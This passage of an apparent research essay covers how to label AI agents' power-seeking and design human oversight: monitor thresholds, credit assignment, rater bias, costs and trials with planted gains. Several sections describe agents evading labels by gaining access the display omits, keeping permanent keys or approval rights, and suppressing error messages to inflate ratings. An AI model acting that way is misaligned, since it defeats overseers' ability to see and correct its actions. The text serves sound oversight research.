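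The researchers kept everything else the same and had each monitor stop a run when its estimated risk passed 50%. Monitors trained on the final outcome stopped between 87% and 93% of the runs that would have succeeded, while those trained on the more precise labels stopped about 28%.

The early steps of failed and successful runs often look alike, so a monitor trained on final outcomes learns to give those steps the average failure rate. If more than half of all runs fail, it can score an ordinary first step above 50%. A power monitor would have the same problem if the team marked all 60 steps of the backup run as power gains. It would rate creating the service account at step 8 as suspicious because of what the agent did at step 44.

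But the fixed threshold exaggerates the advantage. The more precise labels mark fewer steps as failing, which lowers the monitor's scores overall. The monitor would therefore stop fewer runs even if it were no better at telling good runs from bad. The best version also caught only about 44% of failures when the threshold was set so that it wrongly stopped at most 20% of successful runs.

Final outcomes can be useful labels if the team chooses the threshold more carefully. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained monitors only on how runs ended and set thresholds meant to raise false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The monitors warned of 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The paper also varied how far ahead the monitors had to predict. Monitors that predicted failure at any later point in the run gave the earliest warnings, but longer horizons made the labels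 noisier and sometimes reduced the share of failures caught. A team could similarly ask whether an agent will hold excess access within three steps or by the end of the run, and should expect different errors from each question.

### Dividing one label among sixty steps

Training an agent raises the further problem of deciding which actions to encourage or discourage when there is one label for the whole run. Researchers call this credit assignment. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and gives every step of a run the same credit:

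credit = (this run's reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the agent moves the backups in four separate runs. Raters label one run a power gain, which earns a reward of 0, and the other three harmless, which earns each a reward of 1. Training subtracts the average reward, 0.75, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. Every step in the power-gain run therefore gets the same penalty of −1.73, whether the agent was copying a file or creating the permanent key, and every step in the other runs gets +0.58.

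If copying is equally common in all four runs, this does little harm, because the credits cancel (−1.73 + 3 × 0.58 is about zero). The problem is harmless steps that are more common in labelled runs. If the agent checked its permissions six times in the labelled run and twice in each of the others, the total credit for checking is about −6.9, and the agent learns to check less. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives a similar result for tool use. When failed runs contain more tool calls per turn than successful ones, the total credit for calling tools is negative, even if the calls did not cause the failures.

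Equal sharing also rewards bad steps in good runs. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes an agent that took 22 steps to put toilet paper on a holder in a simulated house. Ten were redundant, such as examining the toilet again or walking back and forth, but GRPO rewarded them as much as the four decisive ones. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) warns of the same effect, and *ProAS* (2026) calls it the "uniform credit assignment dilemma". With power labels, an unneeded permission would get positive credit whenever raters overlooked it and called the run harmless.

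Rare power-seeking labels also make training harder. At the 1.4% rate of power-seeking that Azarm and colleagues estimated, about 94% of groups of four runs would contain no power-seeking. If the power label were the only reward, every run in such a group would get the same reward, and the agent would learn nothing from that group.

One alternative is to penalise only the steps that someone identifies as responsible, as *My FAULT* (2026) does for failed tasks. It measures how evenly a method spreads credit with

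evenness = −Σ_t w_t log w_t / log T

where w_t is the share of credit for step t and T is the number of steps. An equal split among all 60 steps of the backup run gives 1, blaming one step gives 0, and an equal split among the four steps with lasting excess (15, 22, 31 and 44) gives 0.34. A low number doesn't mean that the blame is right, so *My FAULT* also compares the most penalised step with the one that a judge considers decisive. Those judgements can be wrong too. In the toilet-paper example, the LLM judge's view of what each step contributed matched the researchers' own on only 16 of 22 steps.

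*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that concentrating credit on some steps can do more harm than sharing it equally among all of them. The agents handled retail customer service, and an automatic checker scored changes to the database. Success took five to eight actions in sequence, such as looking up the customer and the order before entering an exchange. Lookups don't change the database, so in 98% of runs the final entry was the only step with visible progress.

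The researchers trained agents on the same runs and varied only how they divided the credit among steps. The untrained agent scored 0.522 for meeting the tasks' requirements. Sharing the credit equally raised the score to 0.563, while crediting the steps with visible progress lowered it to 0.510. Crediting random steps lowered it about as much, to 0.513. The differences are small and come from a single round of training, but they show that dividing credit according to a state-change summary can make an agent worse.

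These results may apply less to penalties. A customer-service agent has to complete every step of its task, so every step needs encouragement. Discouraging any one of steps 15, 31 and 44 is enough to prevent the lasting payroll access. But if the whole penalty falls on step 44, the agent may keep taking the other two and be one approval away from control that the company can't withdraw. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over every order in which the three steps could have occurred and gives each a third of the blame. This seems fairer than penalizing only step 44, though someone first has to notice that the three steps are connected.

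Teams can also label the steps instead of dividing a number. In *StepSafe* (2026), a language model reads the complete run and finds the first sign of danger and the point where the agent crosses the line. The monitor's target is to let the agent continue until the first sign, ask a person from then until the agent crosses the line, and stop the agent at that point. For the backup run, this could mean asking from step 15 and stopping at step 44. But the labeller has read the ending, so it may mark a sign at step 15 that nobody could have recognised at the time. When the record doesn't support a particular step, *DreamGuard* (2026) sensibly keeps the label for the whole run but leaves the run out of timing tests.

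*The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines another compromise, in which raters judge every k-th step. With k = 10, they would judge steps 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 of the backup run and miss all seven steps that matter. Asking raters what the agent holds at those points would be better. The payroll access would then appear at step 20, the spare credit at step 30, the permanent key at step 40 and the approval rights at step 50.

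### When an agent learns to avoid the label

If a team penalises an agent whenever raters label its actions "power gain", the agent can avoid the penalty by gaining less power or by gaining it in ways the display omits. Suppose that in 1,000 backup runs, the agent creates a permanent key 300 times, adds its account to a privileged group 100 times, and keeps no lasting access 600 times. The display shows keys but not groups. Training eliminates the permanent keys without rewarding either of the other choices, and both become more common in proportion. The agent then joins the group in 100 of every 700 runs, or about 14%, up from 10%.

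Training cut the true rate of lasting access from 40% to 14%, but raters see a fall from 30% to zero. The result is worse if lasting access also makes the job easier, because joining the group is then the only way to get that advantage without a penalty. All 300 runs could switch to joining the group, which would leave the true rate at 40% while the measured rate fell to zero.

Automatic detectors have the same limitation. *Beyond Task Completion* describes training in which a detector checks for a list of forbidden events after every action. The whole run gets a safety reward of 0 if any of these events occurs and 1 otherwise. An agent that gained access in a way not on the list would therefore still get a safety reward of 1.

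Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when people give feedback on events they see only in part. They compare a run's true value with its apparent value, which is the value a rater would expect given what the display shows. Averaged over an agent's runs,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training on the feedback maximises apparent value. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, relative to an agent that maximises true value:

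- Deceptive inflation means that the agent's runs look better while raters overestimate them more.
- Overjustification means that raters underestimate the agent less, but its runs are truly worse.

They prove that if the same events always produce the same display, raters must overestimate an agent that looks best but isn't more than they overestimate an agent that is best but doesn't look it, underestimate it less, or both. This follows because an agent's apparent value equals its true value plus overestimation minus underestimation, and the first agent has a higher apparent value but a lower true value.

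In the paper's example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install a second program. Success is worth 11 points, installing only the drivers is worth 1, and a visible failure is worth −4. The agent can hide a failure by suppressing error messages. If raters subtract one point for concealment, a hidden failure is worth −5. The log then looks as if the agent never tried to install the second program. A rater who thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried gives the log 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 points. This is better than −4, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. Leaving the errors visible scores higher only if the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6, or 83%.

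Overjustification happens when raters are too suspicious. Suppose a second installation adds 5 points but leaves no message when it succeeds, and a detailed log makes the outcome one point worse for the reader. A rater who thinks a silent log means success only 10% of the time gives a quiet success 0.5 points. The agent gets 4 points with the detailed log, so it learns to produce logs that nobody wants. A backup agent could similarly learn to ask the administrator to confirm every copied file, because raters then see that it is under control. The confirmations would take up a day of the administrator's time without making the permanent key any less dangerous.

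Neither effect requires an intention to deceive. The proof assumes simplified raters and an agent that maximises apparent value perfectly, which real training does not achieve, and the examples are deliberately tiny. The proof and examples show the direction of the pressure but can't be used to predict its strength.

### Working backwards from what raters believed

A team could try to correct the labels by asking what the raters thought they were judging. If someone praises the robot hand because they believe it grasped the ball, their feedback is good evidence that they value grasping. Lang and Forré develop this idea by describing each run as a list of features, so that

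rater's score = Σ_f (how far the rater believes feature f is present) × (value of f)

Suppose only two features matter, finishing the move and keeping a permanent key.

| Run | What happened | What the rater believed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finished, no permanent key | Finished, no permanent key | 5 |
| B | Finished, permanent key | Finished, no permanent key | 5 |
| C | Finished, permanent key | Finished, permanent key | 2 |

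A standard learner that sees only runs A and B infers that the key makes no difference. A learner that is also given the rater's beliefs infers that finishing is worth 5 but learns nothing about the key's value. Run C shows that the key is worth −3, so run B deserved a 2, although its rater gave it a 5.

To recover the right values this way, the team has to know which features the rater cares about, which of them each run really has, and which the rater believed it had. The beliefs must also vary enough to separate the features. The method works if the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the combinations that raters believed they saw. Knowing in advance how some values are related can make up for missing variety.

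Ambiguity remains if raters never notice a feature. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in some code, so the feedback is consistent both with a learner that rewards security flaws and with one that penalises them. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator notices the flaw removes the ambiguity. Ambiguity would also remain if raters always noticed permanent keys and payroll access together or not at all, since nobody could tell which of the two had lowered the score.

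The experimental support is slight. Lang and colleagues tested an earlier version, which models the rater's beliefs about whole sequences of events, on four variants of their installation examples with a simulated rater. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that took account of the rater's beliefs found it three times. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback left more than one answer possible. They also prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values if no ambiguity remains.

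Real raters' beliefs are harder to know than those of simulated raters. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might stand in for an exact account of these beliefs, but leave this to future work. For power labels, a team can learn some of these beliefs by asking. If a rater calls step 31 harmless, the team can ask whether the key still works after the job. If the rater says no, the label is about a temporary key and shouldn't teach a model that permanent keys are safe.

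### Storing the display with the label

A table entry like "run 212, step 31, harmless" doesn't contain enough information for any of these corrections. The team has to store exactly what was on the rater's screen, including the wording of the question, any summary or baseline, and the last step the rater could see. If the interface let raters expand sections, the team should also record which ones each rater opened. A link to the log isn't enough, because the log contains things the rater never saw, and a later version of the interface may display it differently.

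*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which trains a system to decide when an agent should ask a person before acting, comes close to this. Its annotators are language models that judge each action from a defined snapshot, which includes the action and the history before it but nothing later. A team that keeps such snapshots can train a model on the same evidence that produced the labels. The team can also choose to give the model more evidence, and it will know which parts the labels can't teach the model to use.

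Storing the displays also lets a team correct mistakes. Suppose the team discovers that its interface cut off the ends of long lines, hiding the expiry dates of some keys. It can use the stored displays to find every key that raters judged without seeing a date, and show those keys to raters again. Otherwise, it can't tell which of its 970 "harmless" keys were judged with the date visible.

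## Combining displays, and testing which works

Each display leaves out something that another shows, so a team could start with one that is quick to review and use the full record for the cases that matter most. The comparison below applies all five displays to the backup run. The likely labels are predictions, not results.

| Display | Visible | Hidden | Likely label | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
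| Single action (step 31) | A new key with no expiry date | Payroll access, approval rights | Harmless | Towards "harmless", for lack of contrary evidence |
| Whole trajectory | All 60 steps in order | Whatever the log omits | Power gain, if the rater connects the steps | Fatigue, and the agent's own account |
| State-change summary | What differs at the end | Temporary account, consent | Power gain | Needed changes can look suspicious |
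| Comparison with the least required | The excess | How the agent got it | Power gain | Depends on who wrote the baseline |
| Resource ledger | Holdings and needs throughout | Influence on people, unlisted combinations | Power gain | Attention goes to the listed rows |

Research on chatbots supports the prediction for single actions. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), people rated a chatbot's replies after seeing different amounts of the preceding conversation. They judged more replies relevant when they had seen none of the conversation, probably because they had no evidence that a reply was irrelevant.

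Raters sometimes need information that isn't in the text they read. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) looked for false claims in emails that AI agents wrote in a simulated market. An automatic check against the simulator's records changed some of the labels, and nobody could have made any of the check's 24 decisions about claims from the text alone. A combination of displays should therefore include at least one that comes from inspecting the systems themselves.

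### The cost of labelling 1,000 runs

Suppose a team wants three raters to label each of 1,000 runs, each 60 steps long. All the times in this table are assumptions.

| Display | Time per judgement | Rating | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | 20 seconds per action | 1,000 hours | 40 hours | 1,040 hours |
| Whole trajectory | 25 minutes | 1,250 hours | 40 hours | 1,290 hours |
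| State-change summary | 4 minutes | 200 hours | 100 hours | 300 hours |
| Comparison | 8 minutes | 400 hours | 350 hours | 750 hours |
| Ledger | 3 minutes | 150 hours | 350 hours | 500 hours |

Labelling every action is nearly as expensive as reading whole runs, because 60 judgements of 20 seconds take 20 minutes.

The building times assume 40 hours to set up a log viewer, or 100 hours to write code that records accounts, permissions and balances. The comparison and the ledger also need a list of what each task required, which is assumed to take 15 minutes per task. If the 1,000 runs repeat only ten tasks, these lists take 2.5 hours instead of 250, and the ledger's total falls to about 250 hours. Shared tools would also save time, because *Annotrace* reports that researchers build a new labelling tool for every study of why agents fail and then throw it away. The comparison's total doesn't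 include the computing needed to run the alternatives.

Measured times for single steps vary widely. In *TRAIL* (2025), annotators went through runs step by step and recorded the type, evidence and impact of each error. This took 30 minutes per run on one benchmark and 40 on another. The runs that the researchers later rechecked averaged 21 and 15 steps respectively, which suggests about 85 seconds per step on the first benchmark and nearly three minutes on the second. At 85 seconds per step, labelling every action would take 4,250 hours. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) measured 5.3 seconds per safety label, which would reduce the total to 265 hours, but those raters were looking at driving scenes, which are much quicker to take in than a change of permissions.

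For whole runs, 25 minutes is plausible. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20 minutes for customer-service runs and 30 for coding runs, though its annotators only had to check errors that LLM judges had already flagged. Sun and colleagues spent 800 hours, or at most 14 minutes per reading. *MAADBench* (2026) gives 27.5 minutes per annotator for another dataset, but this is 84.3 person-hours divided by 184 runs. Three people labelled every run, so if the total covers all of them, each spent about nine minutes per run. *Memento No More* (2025) estimates that someone who already knows the kind of task needs five minutes to read a failed run and identify the mistake.

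None of these times is long enough to read every word of a very long run. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 65,000 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at an ordinary speed. *SearchAuditor* therefore used a language model to suggest suspicious passages, which annotators could correct or reject.

The times for the ledger and the state-change summary are similar to what people need for other condensed displays. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants took an average of 221 seconds per answer with the new interface, but they were judging whether answers were correct, not whether an agent's actions gained power. No similar measurement supports the eight minutes for a comparison.

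### When power gains are rare

Suppose agents gain power in 20 of the 1,000 runs, and raters using one display flag 60% of those runs and 5% of the harmless ones. They would flag 12 runs with real gains and 49 harmless runs, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

Using three raters per run helps if they make mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of them catch a gain is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, and the chance that at least two flag a harmless run is only 0.7%. The majority would flag about 13 real gains and 7 harmless runs. But if a single rater misses eight gains because the display left out the evidence, all three will miss the same eight.

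Rarity also changes how people judge. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed such cells, students missed 51% of them on average. Majority votes missed even more, because when each person is likely to miss a cell, a majority is even more likely to miss it.

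Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in other images with known answers and told participants whether they had judged those correctly. Some groups saw cancerous cells in 20% of these feedback images and others in 50%. Half of the groups answered yes or no, and the others gave a probability.

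With 50% in the feedback images, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Asking for probabilities also reduced misses once the researchers had averaged nine people's answers. The averages were still too low, so they adjusted them with

log-odds after = α × (log-odds before) + β

and chose α and β using the images with known answers. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.5, an average probability of 30% becomes 66%, which turns a "no" into a "yes". When cancerous cells were rare in the feedback images, combined yes-or-no labels missed 28% of them. Adjusting the probabilities, first for each person and then for the group, cut this to about 9%, with false alarms of around 3%. The second adjustment was essential, because adjusting only each person's answers made individual raters miss about 58%.

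A team labelling power could copy this by giving raters practice cases with known answers, half of them showing real gains, and asking for the probability that the agent gained power. But raters recognise a cell in seconds by its appearance, so the benefit may not carry over to judging permissions. Power gains may also occur in far fewer than one in five runs. If only 2% of runs contained gains, a 3% false alarm rate would produce more false flags than correct ones.

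### Starting small and checking some runs again

A layered design spends most of the reading time on a small share of the runs:

1. Three raters label every run from a ledger or a state-change summary, and can open the full record if they need it.
2. Three other people read the full record of every flagged run.
3. They also read a random sample of the unflagged runs, without knowing which runs had a flag.

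Assume that the first stage catches 60% of the gains with 5% false alarms. With a ledger, this stage takes 150 hours. Reading the 61 flagged runs takes another 76 hours and reading 100 unflagged runs takes 125, for a total of 351 hours. Reading every run would take 1,250 hours. If the second readers could see the first label, they would tend to follow it, as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators did with GPT-4's suggestions.

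The third stage is tempting to skip because most unflagged runs are harmless, so reading them feels wasteful. In *Counsel*, Pisupati and colleagues had people review only runs that an LLM judge had flagged, since checking the others would have meant repeating the judge's whole task. The best judge pointed to the right place about 88% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed.

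Even 100 unflagged runs may not be enough to find a missed gain. In the example, eight of the 939 unflagged runs contain one, and a random sample of 100 has a 41% chance of including none of them. If one person reads each run instead of three, the same 125 hours cover 300 runs, and the chance of including at least one missed gain rises to 95%. A single reader is more likely than three to overlook a gain, so the team could use planted cases to measure how often that happens.

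The first sample can also guide later checks. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked 350 LinkedIn records labelled by a language model and found 62 misses but only 8 false positives. After weighting the sample, it estimated that misses caused 91% of the resulting bias, so further checking should go to unflagged records. In a simulation with random errors, a sample of 400 contained 4 misses and 25 false positives, and the method recommended checking both flagged and unflagged records. With 1,500 records, it recommended checking the flagged ones.

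Checking unflagged cases also makes the result depend less on the first stage. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases the AI system flagged, raising its detection rate from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met the target for errors from 17 to 21. When people also did ordinary reviews, the number rose from 25 to 27. The simulation used assumed error rates, but a power study would have the same reason to read some runs that its ledger had not flagged.

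### Whether raters open the full record

The option to open the full record helps only if raters use it. *HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface that shows the web pages behind an agent's answer, with the relevant parts highlighted. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with this interface and four with a standard one. Both interfaces let them open a step-by-step record.

| | Standard interface | Evidence pages first |
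|---|---|---|
| Average time for correct answers | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Accuracy | 75% | 82% |
| Accuracy when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

Participants were clearly faster with the new interface, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more than their accuracy, and some accepted answers after checking only that the agent had taken the expected kinds of action. Participants reached the right answer with the new interface in 46 trials, and they went to the full record first in only two of those.

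The evidence pages were also incomplete, because the language model that selected them found about 86% of the relevant pages. In a power display, the missing 14% might include the page where the agent created its permanent key, and a rater who found the other pages convincing would have little reason to look further.

One remedy is to record what raters open. In *The Perfect Victim* (2023), annotators classified sentences from court judgments and revealed more of the text only when they couldn't decide without it. The interface logged each extra sentence, so the researchers knew how much context each label needed. A team labelling power could also open the full record automatically for a random tenth of the runs. If this reveals gains that raters would otherwise have missed, the raters aren't opening the record often enough.

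In another approach, people read everything with a model's draft beside it. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used this for 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps. Two people reviewed each failed run, and their kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94 on the main labels. Some of that agreement may come from seeing the same draft, so these values can't be compared fairly with those from people who worked without one.

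### Labelling before and after more evidence

Raters can't forget what they have seen, so the order in which they see the evidence matters. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asked people whether one statement followed from another, and repeated some of the items with images. Annotators always saw the text version first, because the researchers thought the images might influence how they read the text. The annotators gave a label, a reason and a confidence score each time.

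For the backup run, raters could judge the ledger first and then the full record. A rater might change "harmless" to "power gain" after opening the record because the ledger had no row for approval rights. The team would then know to add that row.

But raters may also stick to their first answer because they have committed to it. To check for this, a second group can judge the full record from the start. Suppose the first group flags 8% of runs from the ledger and 12% after reading the record, while the second group flags 15%. If the gap between 12% and 15% is larger than chance would explain, the ledger probably influenced the first group's final labels.

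Some labels also change when the evidence stays the same. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label contrasting phrases in research papers, for example as "annoying". The researchers secretly repeated 80 items. One annotator gave the same label as before on 61 of them, and the other on 67. One annotator also marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10% in a second batch on other days. If 20% of labels change after raters see the full record, much of that change could be ordinary inconsistency. A team can estimate how much by showing raters some runs twice in the same display.

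The cases a rater has just seen can also affect the next rating. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, after reading several highly subjective texts, noticed a tendency to rate the next ones as less subjective. Similarly, a $4,400 excess may look small after a case in which an agent kept $400,000. Showing each rater the cases in a different random order doesn't remove this effect, but it stops the effect from consistently favouring one display.

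### A trial of the five displays

To compare the displays, a team needs runs with known answers. It can make these by planting power gains in otherwise ordinary runs and pairing each with a closely matched harmless run. If the question is whether the agent finished with more power than the task needed, the pairs could look like this.

| Kind of gain | Planted version | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
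| Visible in one step | A key with no expiry date | A key that expires when the job ends |
| Combined | Rights to request and to approve the same changes, gained 20 steps apart | Rights to request and to view them |
| Delayed | A scheduled job that makes the agent an administrator at midnight | A scheduled job that checks the copies at midnight |
| Passed on | Spare credit sent to a second agent that the first controls | Spare credit returned to the company |

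The combined version should use permissions that the task allows separately but not together. Otherwise, raters could flag the run for one suspicious permission without noticing the combination.

The team also has to check that its planted gains are real. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) checked its bad actions by running each one and its correct counterpart from the same starting point and comparing the resulting databases. Two language models also judged a sample of the pairs, but they agreed with the database check on only 59% and 68% of the bad actions. For power, the team can also try to use the planted access, then see whether the company can withdraw it.

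Each rater should be randomly assigned to one display, because a rater who learns of a gain from the ledger may start looking for it in other displays. A different group of raters then judges the same runs in each display. The instructions must also be the same for every display, because, as *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) notes, telling annotators how their labels will be used changes their judgements even when the material is the same.

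The team should measure misses, false alarms, the time raters take, and their confidence, especially when their labels are wrong. Measuring only misses would favour a display that makes raters suspicious of everything. For example, suppose one display catches 60% of gains with 5% false alarms, and another catches 75% with 20%. In 1,000 runs, 20 of which contain gains, the second display finds three more gains but flags 147 more harmless runs. If three people then spend 25 minutes each reading every one of those harmless runs, finding the three extra gains adds about 184 hours of work.

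### How many judgements the trial needs

To detect a difference between two displays that catch shares p₁ and p₂ of the real gains, each display needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements of runs with a real gain, where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets the chance of finding a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 60% and 75%, n is 152. By the same formula, telling a false alarm rate of 5% from one of 10% takes 435 judgements of harmless runs. That makes 587 judgements per display. At the assumed times, one judgement in each of the five displays takes 60 minutes in total, so the trial would need about 587 hours of rating.

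The figure of 152 judgements per display assumes that the judgements are independent, which they aren't if each rater judges many runs. Some raters are more suspicious than others, and this affects all their answers. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is how strongly one rater's judgements resemble each other. If each rater judges ten runs with real gains and ρ is 0.1, the requirement rises from 152 judgements to 289, or about 29 raters per display. The planted gains must also vary, because 289 judgements of the same permanent key would provide little evidence about other kinds of power.

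Testing every display against every other requires ten comparisons, so some differences may appear by chance. A strict correction raises the required sample from the basic 152 to about 258. A team with less money could choose one comparison in advance, such as the ledger against the whole trajectory.

A trial with so many planted gains may also overstate how well raters would do in practice. About a quarter of the 587 runs contain a gain, and Epping and colleagues found that people miss more positive cases when those cases are rarer. If only 2% of runs contained a gain, collecting 152 judgements of runs with gains would take 7,600 judgements per display. That would take 380 hours for the ledger and nearly 3,200 for whole trajectories. The team could run the 2% version only for the ledger, compare its miss rate with the main trial's, and treat the difference as a rough warning about the other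 displays.

Planted cases also reflect their designers' ideas about power. A team that forgets approval rights when it builds the ledger may forget them again when it plants the gains, and the ledger will then do very well in the trial. This is less likely if different people plant the gains without seeing the ledger's rows. The team can also add cases from practice, using gains that the first display missed and that were found in the random sample of unflagged runs.
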